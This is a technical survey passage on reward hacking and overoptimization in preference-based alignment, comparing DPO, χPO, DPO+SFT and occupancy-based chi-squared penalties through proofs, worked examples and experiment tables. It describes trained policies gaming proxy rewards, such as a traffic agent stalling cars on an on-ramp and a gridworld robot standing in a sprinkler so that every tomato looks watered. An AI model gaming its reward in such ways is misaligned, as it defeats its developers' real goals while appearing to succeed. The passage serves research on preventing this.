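Write z for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot help, so the derivative of the objective with respect to π(y) must be the same for every response. Chi-squared contributes −β(z − 1) to that derivative and KL contributes −β(log z + 1). Hence

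r(y) = β · (z + log z) + constant.

DPO has log z in place of z + log z. As in DPO, the constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The loss for one comparison becomes

−log σ( clip[ β · φ(z_w) − β · φ(z_l) ] ), with φ(z) = z + log z,

where z_w and z_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. If true rewards span a range R, the clip keeps the difference between −2R and 2R.

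The KL term keeps the ratio z positive for every response. Under a pure chi-squared penalty, the equation would be r(y) = βz + constant, and a response with a low enough reward would need a negative ratio. The optimal policy would give such a response zero probability, so its reward could no longer be recovered from the policy. The KL term prevents this because its logarithm falls without limit as z approaches zero. Huang and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee for z + γ log z with any γ greater than 0 and at most 1.

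Chi-squared does the work of limiting large ratios. Probabilities sum to one, so at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less, and its φ is at most 1. No reward exceeds another by more than R, so φ(z) is at most 1 + R/β for every response. For z above 1 the logarithm is positive, which leaves

z ≤ 1 + R/β.

With a KL penalty alone, the ratio can approach exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is about 22,000, compared with 11 when the chi-squared term is added.

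The restraint applies only to increases in probability, since φ behaves like z for large ratios but like log z for small ones. To fit a reward difference of 1 at β = 0.1, χPO can make the preferred response about nine times as likely or cut the rejected one to about an eight-thousandth of its former probability. χPO's loss, like DPO's, also depends only on responses in the preference data. In the earlier example with two contradictory comparisons of y₁ and y₂, a policy that moves nearly all its probability to y₃, which is not in the data, still minimizes the χPO loss. The theorem needs a separate assumption to deal with such policies.

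### The guarantee and its assumptions

Huang and colleagues assume that the reference policy wrote the responses in the n comparisons and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. They add two conditions on Π, the set of policies that training can choose from:

- Realizability: Π contains the optimal policy for the true reward under the combined penalty.
- Bounded implicit rewards: for every policy in Π and every pair of responses, β · φ differs by at most V.

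Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the χPO policy π satisfies the following for every target policy π* at once, up to constant factors:

G(π*) − G(π) ≲ V e^(2R) · √(C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n) + β · C(π*) + V² e^(4R) · log(|Π|/δ) / (βn).

The three terms match those in the short argument above, with ε² shrinking in proportion to 1/n. The second term grows with β because a strong penalty undervalues good policies that differ from the reference policy. The third term, which represents overoptimization, grows as β shrinks. With the best β for a given target, the whole bound is proportional to the first term.

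This guarantee relies on single-policy coverage, because only the target's coefficient appears in it. If the reference policy covers some good policy well, χPO will be nearly as good as that policy, however badly the data cover the alternatives. The reference policy is itself a possible target with C = 1, so with enough data χPO can't end up much worse than the reference policy. DPO's guarantees depend on all-policy coverage, the largest C of any policy in Π, so a single badly covered policy can weaken them even when the target is well covered.

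Realizability is a standard assumption in this field, but the bound on implicit rewards deserves more scrutiny because it already limits every policy in Π to ratios of roughly V/β, even on responses that appear in no comparison. Huang and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the problem trivial. The optimal χPO policy satisfies such a bound, so a developer loses nothing by discarding policies that violate it. By contrast, any set containing the optimal KL-penalized policy would have to allow ratios near exp(R/β). But checking the bound on every pair of possible responses is impractical for a language model, and clipping the loss affects only the pairs in the preference data.

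The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model. A response with a reward lead of 8 wins 99.97% of comparisons and one with a lead of 10 wins 99.995%, so the two leads are hard to distinguish from comparison data. Each extra point of reward range multiplies the number of comparisons needed by e⁴, or about 55, before counting any change in V. The constants are also large. With R = V = 1, a target with C = 2 and only 1,000 candidate policies, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 500 million comparisons. The theorem helps identify which quantities matter, but a developer can't use it to decide how much data to collect.

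Long responses make the coefficient C large. If each of 200 tokens independently contributed a factor of 1.05, C would be about 17,000, and the error bound would grow 130-fold. The theorem treats a whole response as one action, so it applies to responses of any length, but its guarantee is weak for targets that far from the reference policy.

Choosing β is also difficult because the best value depends on the coverage of the target, which nobody knows in advance. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n doesn't require knowing the coverage, but the bound then grows with C(π*) instead of its square root. In one setting, Huang and colleagues prove that some β achieves the better rate for all targets at once, but they say it is unclear how to find that β from data. χPO therefore still needs an independent measure of quality for tuning, as early stopping does.

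Huang and colleagues also analyse a version that uses a separate reward model and could be trained with PPO. Its penalty uses the ratio π/(π_ref + ηπ), which cannot exceed 1/η. This version needs no bound V on implicit rewards, and it applies the penalty to the policy's own responses, including those missing from the comparisons. The policy-training stage needs only unlabeled prompts, so a developer can reduce the error from that stage without collecting more labels. They report no experiments with this version.

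*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out that KL-regularized alignment now has offline and online guarantees too, so a guarantee does not require chi-squared divergence.

### An example with four responses

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. With n = 10 comparisons in the dataset, the reference policy gives y₀, y₁, y₂ and y₃ with probabilities 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40. Only two reward functions are possible. Both give y₀ a reward of 0.5 and y₃ a reward of 0. The true one gives y₁ a reward of 1 and y₂ a reward of 0, and the false one swaps those two rewards.

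Ten comparisons contain 20 responses, and there is a 12% chance that none of them is y₁ or y₂. In that case both reward functions fit the data equally well, so no method could learn that y₁ is best, and training may choose the false function. But y₀ is a safe choice, since it is common in the data and both functions give it the same reward.

The table shows the optimal policies when training has settled on the false reward function.

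| Policy | Probability of y₀, y₁, y₂, y₃ | KL (nats) | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50, 0.05, 0.05, 0.40 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.300 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.06, 0.00, 0.94, 0.00 | 2.61 | 17.5 | 0.032 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 0.72, 0.00, 0.26, 0.02 | 0.63 | 2.4 | 0.364 |
| DPO, β = 0.27 | 0.56, 0.01, 0.36, 0.07 | 0.63 | 3.2 | 0.290 |
| DPO, β = 0.56 | 0.62, 0.03, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.3 | 0.335 |

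At β = 0.1, DPO puts 94% of its probability on the wrong response, compared with 26% for χPO. DPO also lowers the probability of both responses in the data, while χPO raises the probability of y₀. Huang and colleagues suggest that pessimism can reduce the likelihood displacement seen in DPO.

DPO drifts much further at the same β, so it is fairer to compare the two policies at the same KL, 0.63 nats. χPO still has the higher true reward, 0.364 against 0.290, although its reward under the false function is slightly lower. Changing the divergence moves the policy off the path that a KL penalty and idealized early stopping share, and in this example it raises the true reward achievable at a given KL.

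The advantage is smaller when each method uses its best β. DPO reaches 0.335 at β = 0.56, and χPO reaches 0.373 at about β = 0.14. To show that no choice of β fixes DPO, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, on which y₀ earns a small reward and the other responses earn nothing. A large β keeps the policy too close to the reference policy to collect that reward, while a small β causes overoptimization on the first prompt. With constant probability, DPO falls short of always answering y₀ by at least an amount proportional to 1/log n. For χPO, the shortfall is at most proportional to 1/√n. Halving DPO's bound requires squaring the number of comparisons, while halving χPO's requires four times as many.

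In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) object that this example changes the probability of responses that never appear in the data, which gradient training would not do. They are right if each response has its own parameter. But responses in a language model share parameters, and the small recurrent network that Rafailov and colleagues trained did move probability to sequences outside its data. Still, the example picks the worst response outside the data by breaking the tie in favour of the false reward, and nothing in gradient training forces that choice.

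### Adding a supervised term to DPO

A simpler proposal keeps DPO's loss and adds a reward for imitating good responses. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) calls the result RPO, and other papers call it DPO+SFT, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. The loss becomes

DPO loss − ηβ · E[log π(y)],

averaged over responses from a baseline policy, with η setting the strength. In DPO, β changes only how much weight each comparison gets in an update. The added term changes the update's direction, because it always pushes up the probability of baseline responses.

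The justification starts from a pessimistic game in which an adversary picks, for each candidate policy, the reward function that makes it look worst while still fitting the comparisons reasonably well. The developer chooses the policy that does best against this adversary. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* proves a single-policy guarantee for this game with general reward functions, but the game is hard to solve directly when the policy is a language model. If the adversary moves first instead, the problem reduces to the simple loss above.

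The order of moves doesn't affect the value of the game when the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in the set is also in it. Rewards that are linear in fixed features meet this condition, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't.

The four-response example shows why convexity matters. The true and false reward functions fit the data equally well. The supervised term can't distinguish them either, because the reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ the same probability and the policies the two functions produce imitate it equally well. DPO+SFT may therefore return the same bad policy as DPO for any η. If the average of the two functions were allowed, the adversary would choose it, and y₀, y₁ and y₂ would all have a reward of 0.5. At β = 0.1, the resulting policy returns y₀ 83% of the time, splits most of the rest between y₁ and y₂,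 and has a true reward of 0.498, well above χPO's 0.364.

Huang and colleagues conclude that DPO+SFT is "insufficient to mitigate overoptimization". Their example proves that the guarantee can fail without convexity, but it doesn't show how often the added term fails in practice, where the baseline responses may well help to choose between reward functions.

### Data from other models, and preferences without scores

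χPO's theorem depends on π_ref having two roles. It is the policy from which training measures drift, and it is also the policy that wrote the responses in the data. If another distribution μ supplied the responses, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument would produce Σ π(y)²/μ(y), and a small chi-squared divergence from π_ref would no longer limit the error. Barla and colleagues point out that developers often violate this assumption. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from a pool of models including GPT-4, whose probabilities outside developers can't access.

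Rashidinejad and Tian prove that χPO can fail. In their first construction, the initial policy gives three responses equal probability. More than half of the responses in the data are the best one, while a bad response is so rare that it may appear only once. A response whose reward is 1 point lower still wins 27% of comparisons. If the bad response wins its only comparison, DPO, IPO and χPO all give it too much weight. For χPO with β up to 1/3, the reward falls short by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least 10% however large the dataset is. The 10% comes from multiplying the 37% chance that a response with frequency 1/N appears exactly once in N draws by the 27% chance that it wins.

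In their second construction, the initial policy is already the best available, but a good, rare response loses a comparison by chance, and training makes the policy worse. DPO+SFT also fails here, as does χPO with β up to 1. Neither result contradicts Huang and colleagues' theorem, because the data don't come from the initial policy. Rashidinejad and Tian propose POWER, a method whose guarantee compares it with the best policy that the data cover, even if that policy is far from the initial one. Barla and colleagues' ensemble method also doesn't require knowing where the data came from, but its single-policy guarantee covers only the tabular setting, with finite lists of prompts and responses.

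Huang and colleagues prove another limit for preferences that no single score can explain, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The natural goal is then a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. They construct two cases in which the reference policy covers such a policy well, since the unbeaten policy gives each response at most twice the probability that the reference does. Yet for any algorithm and any amount of data, in at least one of the cases some rival to the learned policy is preferred about 53% of the time or more, on average. Covering the unbeaten policy isn't enough because confirming that it is unbeaten requires data about its rivals. An iterative version of χPO has a guarantee if, for every policy, the data also cover some rival that does nearly as well against it as any other.

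### Experiments on summaries and chat

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Reddit summaries by training Pythia-1B on about 93,000 comparisons, using three random seeds. GPT-4o compared the trained model's summaries of 512 posts with those in the dataset. The table gives win rates for the final checkpoint of each run, with standard errors.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
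| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

χPO and DPO did not differ significantly after one epoch at β = 0.05, a common setting for DPO. χPO's advantage came from being less sensitive to long training and a weak penalty. At β = 0.005, DPO collapsed while χPO's win rate stayed above 50%. Longer training still hurt χPO, whose win rate at β = 0.05 fell by 8 points between two and four epochs.

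These results don't show that χPO beats DPO with early stopping. In the two-epoch runs that Huang and colleagues tracked, DPO peaked after about half an epoch and then declined, while χPO kept improving before levelling off. A developer who evaluated DPO frequently during training could have stopped near its peak. Even among the final checkpoints in the table, the best DPO result is within a point of the best χPO result. χPO also had a much lower KL divergence than DPO at the same β, so some of its advantage may come from staying closer to the reference model. Huang and colleagues didn't report win rates at equal KL.

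χPO received more tuning as well. Large probability ratios sometimes made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues replaced φ with z^α + γ log z and searched over two values each of α and γ. The settings differed between rows of the table. Only the run with two epochs at β = 0.05 used the chi-squared form, α = 1. The others used α = ¼, which corresponds to a divergence between KL and chi-squared. For R = 1 and β = 0.005, this form would allow ratios of more than a billion, compared with about 200 for chi-squared and 10⁸⁶ for DPO. Choosing the best of four equally good settings by their measured win rates would add roughly one standard error on average, which is more than χPO's lead in the first row. It could not explain the gaps at β = 0.005.

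The theorem also doesn't cover this experiment. It assumes that the reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset, but these summaries date from 2020, before Pythia existed. χPO's robustness here is encouraging evidence that the method can work without that assumption, but the proof doesn't explain it.

In an independent summarization experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, χPO avoided DPO's late decline at β = 0.01, which supports the claim that a stronger divergence helps when β is small. DPO+SFT also declined, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' doubts about it. The gold reward model had 8 billion parameters and agreed with 75% of held-out human preferences.

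χPO did less well at β = 0.05. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, its win rate was 67.2%, about 4 points below DPO's and close to DPO+SFT's 66.5%. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, χPO scored 5.09, DPO 5.39 and DPO+SFT 5.29. χPO beat DPO only on AlpacaEval 2.0. A stronger restraint can reduce performance when ordinary DPO has not yet overoptimized, as the β · C(π*) term in the theorem would suggest.

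*SquareχPO* (2025), a later theoretical paper, adapts the method to settings that require privacy for the people who gave the preferences or robustness to corrupted data.

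## Chi-squared penalties on the states a policy visits

χPO treats each response as a single action, which suits a model that answers a prompt once. An agent that manages traffic or a patient's insulin takes many actions, and each one changes the situations it faces later. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, apply a chi-squared penalty to those situations as well as to the actions. They also prove a lower bound on how much a policy's true reward has improved.

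### When optimizing a proxy counts as hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Requiring a correlation rules out rewards that nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The proxy and the true reward can still disagree by any amount on states and actions that the reference policy rarely produces.

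In their traffic simulation, a few automated cars share a highway with human drivers, and the true goal is short commutes. The proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes as long as the automated cars drive like people. A policy trained on the proxy learned to stop on the on-ramp, which sped up traffic on the highway but left the cars behind waiting indefinitely.

A policy can overoptimize without hacking in this sense. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO, the gold reward declines after its peak but stays above the reference policy's level until the KL divergence reaches 7.4 times its value at the peak.

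A high correlation doesn't prevent hacking. In the first three-response example, where the proxy overrates the rare response C, the correlation under the reference policy is 0.88, but always answering C lowers the average quality from 0.743 to 0.400.

### A lower bound on true improvement

The bound uses occupancy measures, as the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues did. A policy's occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the share of time it spends taking action a in state s, with a visit at step t weighted by γ^t for a discount factor γ below 1. The chi-squared divergence between two occupancy measures uses the ratio μ(s, a)/μ_ref(s, a) instead of the ratio of response probabilities.

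Write ρ for the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy. Let Δ_proxy and Δ_true be the policy's gains over the reference policy, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. If the policy never visits a pair that the reference policy never visits, then

Δ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [Δ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

The first term in the brackets is the gain the developer can see. The second is the largest part of that gain that could be false. This second term grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy and shrinks as the correlation approaches 1.

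The proof, like the analysis of χPO, uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, then subtracts ρ times the true reward from the proxy, which leaves a remainder with mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². By the inequality, the remainder's average under another policy is at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²). That average also equals Δ_proxy − ρ · Δ_true, and rearranging gives the bound. It holds even with heavy-tailed errors, as long as the variances are finite.

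For a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the bound is positive while the chi-squared divergence is below 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 1.33 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 5.3 at 0.9. The same inequality shows that this gain requires a divergence of at least 1, which leaves only a narrow range, from 1 to about 1.33, at a correlation of 0.5. For the bound to be positive at that correlation, the policy must achieve at least 87% of the largest proxy gain possible at its divergence, compared with 44% at a correlation of 0.9.

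The table applies the bound to the KL-penalized policies from the three-response example. Gains are in standard deviations.

| β | χ² | Proxy gain | Lower bound on true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.9 | 1.03 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.005 | 23 | 1.16 | −1.29 | −1.20 |

The proxy gain rises in every row, but the bound peaks at β = 0.03, where the true gain is also highest. The bound applies to any policy, however it was trained. A developer who knew ρ could use the bound to choose a checkpoint from an unpenalized run, so the theorem alone is not a reason to prefer a penalty over early stopping.

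### When the bound cannot be positive

A positive bound guarantees that the true reward has improved. But Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation below 1, there are cases where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound. Their construction for ρ = 0.5 amounts to three events that are equally common under the reference policy. In the first the agent chooses action A, in the second it chooses action B, and in the third it has no choice.

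| | Action A | Action B | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| True reward | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Another possible true reward | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Always choosing A raises the proxy by 0.41 standard deviations and the true reward by 0.82, yet the bound is −0.60. The last row, added here for illustration, gives another reward function that has a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy. Under it, the same change would lower the true reward by 0.41. The bound has to be negative because a developer who knows only the correlation can't tell which of the two reward functions is right.

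There are also cases, again for any correlation, where maximizing the bound produces the best policy under the true reward. And since the reference policy itself has a bound of zero, exact maximization can never end in reward hacking. To maximize the bound, a developer would train on

average proxy reward − β · √χ², with β = σ_proxy · √(1 − ρ²),

where σ_proxy is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy.

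Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound by finding the worst true reward that has the given correlation:

Δ_true ≥ ρ · Δ_proxy − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − Δ_proxy²).

A little algebra shows that it is positive under exactly the same condition, so it doesn't let a developer certify any more policies as improvements. But it measures the gain or loss better, giving −0.41 in the example with actions A and B and equaling the true gain in every row of the earlier table.

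### Small changes in action, large changes in state

The usual RLHF penalty compares the trained policy's choices with the reference policy's in each state the trained policy reaches, but it doesn't account for whether the reference policy would have reached that state. The effect of this omission is clearest in a simulation of type 1 diabetes, where the policy doses insulin and the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin over the patient's health. One policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, so the penalty on its actions was small, but over time the shortfall pushed glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

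In a simpler system, an agent starts in a good state and has a 1% chance per step of leaving it permanently. With γ = 0.99, it spends about 50% of its discounted time in the bad state. Doubling the chance of leaving to 2% adds only 0.004 nats of KL divergence per step in the good state, but increases the share of discounted time in the bad state to 66%.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar system to prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee improvement. For any divergence in a broad class and any scaling chosen in advance, they construct a case where a policy scores better than the reference policy on the penalized objective but has a lower true reward. Their theorem averages the action penalty over time. Cohen and colleagues recommended totals over averages for a related reason, and a discounted total would also be stricter here, at 0.13 nats. The discounted total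 is never smaller than the KL divergence between the occupancy measures, but it still doesn't limit their chi-squared divergence.

For a chatbot that answers once, the distinction disappears. The state is the prompt, which the policy doesn't control, so the ratio of occupancies equals the ratio of response probabilities. If each token counts as a separate action, the two kinds of KL penalty still agree when the token penalties are added up, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text. The proof for tokens covers only KL, because chi-squared compounds along a response instead of adding up.

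### Estimating the divergence

A traffic simulation has too many states to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the occupancy ratio with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the current policy's state–action pairs from the reference policy's. Its ideal output is the logarithm of the ratio. If the current policy visits a pair 20 times as often as the reference policy does, the ideal output is log 20, or about 3.0.

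They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, or ORPO. It has nothing to do with odds-ratio preference optimization, a direct preference method with the same abbreviation. Each round works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and the reference policy to collect states and actions from both.
2. Train the discriminator on them.
3. Estimate χ² by averaging the ratio minus one over the current policy's pairs.
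4. Subtract (β/√χ²) · (ratio − 1) from the proxy reward of each pair.
5. Update the policy with PPO on the adjusted rewards.

A version with KL subtracts β times the discriminator's output instead.

Because large ratios make the calculation unstable, the researchers capped the penalty on each pair and dropped the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating χ². Training crashed without the cap, though making it ten times larger or smaller changed little. Capping and trimming weaken the link to the theorem, which depends on large ratios. If a policy spends 0.5% of its time on behaviour 1,000 times as common as under the reference policy, that behaviour adds 5 to χ², and the trimmed estimate can miss all of it.

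Liu and colleagues also say the discriminator was undertrained. They found that ORPO policies still visited states that the reference policy never did, and the bound doesn't apply to such policies. More discriminator training greatly reduced these visits.

### Results in four control tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in RLHF and four control tasks. Besides traffic and glucose, the control tasks were a pandemic simulation and a small gridworld. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political damage from lockdowns. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.

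The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
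| KL, state occupancy | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.62 |
| Chi-squared, state occupancy | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| KL, state–action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 7.32 |
| Chi-squared, state–action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The two KL occupancy scores for tomatoes come from the paper's full results, because its summary table lists lower scores (7.07 and 6.86) for a different coefficient.

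Penalizing occupancy instead of actions made the biggest difference in glucose control. Action penalties left the patient slightly worse off than the reference policy did, while the best occupancy penalty closed 86% of the gap to training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, action penalties barely changed the true reward, and the best occupancy penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap. In the traffic task, action penalties already achieved most of the possible gain.

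These experiments are stronger evidence for penalizing occupancy than for replacing KL with chi-squared. Chi-squared was clearly better than KL in the tomato gridworld, but the two were close in glucose control when the penalty covered both states and actions, and a KL penalty on states scored best in the pandemic task.

### Results in RLHF

The RLHF experiment used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a proxy reward model with 70 million and a gold reward model with 8 billion. With the best coefficients, the gold reward was 16.94 ± 0.07 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 ± 0.27 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 without a penalty. The gap between the chi-squared and KL rewards is about half the standard deviation of the KL runs.

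The chi-squared penalty was more reliable than the KL penalty. GPT-4o-mini preferred the chi-squared policies to the reference policy between 52.0% and 54.0% of the time. For the KL policies the range was 11.9% to 53.8%, because one of the five runs collapsed. The chi-squared policies also earned a higher gold reward than the reference policy at five of the nine coefficients tested, while the KL policies did so at only two.

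However, the KL penalty in this experiment wasn't the usual one. With w for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), the researchers added these terms to the loss:

KL: β · (log w + 1/w − 1)
Chi-squared: β · (w + 1/w − 2)

Both have the correct average. But the KL term is the K3 estimator, which Shah and colleagues showed has the wrong gradient when used in the loss. Averaged over responses from the current policy, its gradient is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), which swaps the two policies. This divergence does little to stop the policy from favoring responses that are rare under the reference policy. If a policy gives one such response half the time and otherwise copies the reference policy, the divergence is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, however rare that response was under the reference policy.

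The gradient of the chi-squared term equals the gradient of the swapped KL plus half the gradient of chi-squared. The experiment therefore tested whether adding chi-squared to the swapped KL helps, and the addition did make training more stable. A KL penalty in the reward could have been a stronger baseline. The experiment also penalized chi-squared itself, while the penalty in the theorem is its square root.

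### Coefficients and the missing baseline

The researchers chose each coefficient by the resulting true reward, a method Liu and colleagues call "infeasible in practice". Every penalty had this advantage, so it doesn't explain the differences between them, but it makes gains over the reference policy look easier to obtain than they are.

The choice matters most in glucose control. The state–action chi-squared penalty scored −47.5 thousand at β = 0.01 but −113.3 thousand at β = 0.05, far below the reference policy. In this task σ_proxy is also 0.05, and with a coefficient that large the theorem rules out such a result at any positive correlation. So either training failed to maximize the penalized objective, or the policy visited states outside the theorem's scope.

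No experiment in the paper or its appendix stops an unpenalized run early. In traffic, pandemic, glucose and RLHF, training began from the reference policy or a copy of it. An unpenalized glucose run stopped at the first step would have scored about −72.6 thousand instead of −599.0 thousand. The comparison with unpenalized training therefore shows how much worse a run does when it is never stopped. To match the occupancy penalty, an early-stopped run would have to pass through a policy that scores about −47.6 thousand. Action penalties failed at every coefficient, which gives some reason to doubt that an unpenalized run would reach such a policy, if both kinds of training pass through similar policies, but nobody has tested this.

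There may be no coefficient β that works. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, compared three policies in each of four gridworlds: a safe reference policy, a hacking policy trained on the proxy and a good policy trained on the true reward. They asked whether any β would rank the good policy first. Suppose the good policy gains 1 point of proxy reward over the reference policy at a distance of 1, and the hacking policy gains 5 points at a distance of 2. The good policy beats the reference policy only if β is below 1, and beats the hacking policy only if β is above 4, so no β ranks it first.

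When policies chose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value, a suitable β existed for every seed in one gridworld and for none in the other three, under both KL and √χ². When policies usually took the action with the highest estimated value, a suitable β existed for 0% to 60% of seeds, depending on the gridworld and the divergence.

This test considers only three fixed policies, so a penalized run might still find another that improves on the reference policy. The test also explains why a tomato gridworld could look easy in one paper and hard in the other. Laidlaw and colleagues made their reference policy by training on the true reward and adding 10% random actions, so a much better policy was close to it. Opryshko and colleagues used a policy trained briefly in a version without the exploit. Their own method screens new experiences before the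 agent learns from them, but it needs initial data free of hacking.

Liu and colleagues instead train directly on their tighter bound. Its penalty depends on χ² − Δ_proxy², so it applies only to drift beyond the minimum needed for the proxy gain. Across the same five environments, their policies had better worst-case rewards than ORPO's and remained competitive on the true reward. The first result is less surprising because they trained for worst-case reward. They also used worst-case reward to choose the assumed correlation, which doesn't require access to the true reward.

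### Language-model agents

Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy penalties to start to differ once developers train language models over many turns or with tools. Whether they do depends on what counts as a state. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses a KL penalty on occupancy to derive DMPO, a version of DPO for agents that shop online or do household tasks in text simulations. It defines the state as the whole transcript so far.

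A transcript's probability is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the environment's reply probabilities. Given the earlier transcript, each reply is equally likely under both policies, so the reply probabilities cancel in the occupancy ratio. Only the agent's probability ratios remain, so the method needs no discriminator. Early actions count for more because they appear in every later state. In a ten-step task with γ = 0.9, the first action has a weight of 1, the sixth 0.37 and the tenth 0.06.

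When the state is the whole transcript, a KL penalty on occupancy equals the discounted sum of the action penalties, so it adds no protection. A chi-squared penalty would differ, but it would also penalize harmless changes of wording that accumulate over a long transcript. Defining the state as the condition of the agent's files or accounts would be closer to the glucose example, since different sequences of actions could lead to the same state. Developers would then have to decide what the state should record and estimate the occupancy ratios again.

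Like DPO, DMPO learns from a fixed set of trajectories, so it gets no feedback on the agent's new behavior. Shi and colleagues studied noisy data and task performance, but not whether agents exploit a flawed reward.

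## Other divergences, and guarantees that keep KL

KL and chi-squared belong to a family called f-divergences, which differ in how heavily they penalize raising or lowering a response's probability. Researchers have tried several others in place of KL. There is also a case for keeping the KL penalty and changing the reward, either by lowering uncertain scores or by choosing more carefully which responses people label.

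### The f-divergence family

Let z again be the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). Any convex function f with f(1) = 0 that is strictly convex around 1 defines a divergence

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) · f(z).

Suppose training maximizes E[r(y)] − β · D_f(π ‖ π_ref). As in the derivation of χPO, every response with a positive probability under the optimal policy satisfies

r(y) = β · f′(z) + constant.

The derivative f′ therefore determines how much higher a response's reward must be than another's for the response to reach a given ratio. The last two columns of the table compare a response with one whose probability stays the same.

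| Divergence | f(z) | f′(z) | Lead needed to become 100 times as likely | Deficit needed to become a hundredth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | z log z | log z + 1 | 4.6β | 4.6β |
| Forward KL | −log z | −1/z | 0.99β | 99β |
| Jensen–Shannon | z log z − (z + 1) log[(z + 1)/2] | log[2z/(1 + z)] | 0.68β | 3.9β |
| Alpha, with α = ½ | 2(√z − 1)² | 2(1 − 1/√z) | 1.8β | 18β |
| Chi-squared | (z − 1)² | 2(z − 1) | 198β | 1.98β |

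The usual penalty is reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), and forward KL swaps the two policies. Alpha-divergences with α between 0 and 1 lie between reverse and forward KL, approaching reverse KL as α nears 0.

Of the alternatives in the table, only chi-squared penalizes a large increase in probability more heavily than reverse KL does. In an earlier example, a bad response had a reference probability of 0.0001 and a proxy reward 5 points above the rest. With β = 1, the optimal policy produces that response 1.5% of the time under reverse KL and 0.035% of the time under chi-squared. The figure is 80% under forward KL, 84% under the alpha-divergence and 99% under Jensen–Shannon. Making the response even rarer under the reference policy would barely change these last three figures, because a limited reward lead (β for forward KL) is enough for the optimal policy to raise a response's probability by any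 factor. A larger β would help. With β = 6, the figure under forward KL falls to 0.06%. But to choose that β, a developer would need to know how much the proxy can overrate a response.

### DPO with other divergences

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended DPO to this family. Their method, f-DPO, substitutes the formula for r(y) into the Bradley–Terry model, as DPO and χPO do. The loss for one comparison is

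−log σ(β · f′(z_w) − β · f′(z_l)),

where z_w and z_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. Reverse KL gives ordinary DPO.

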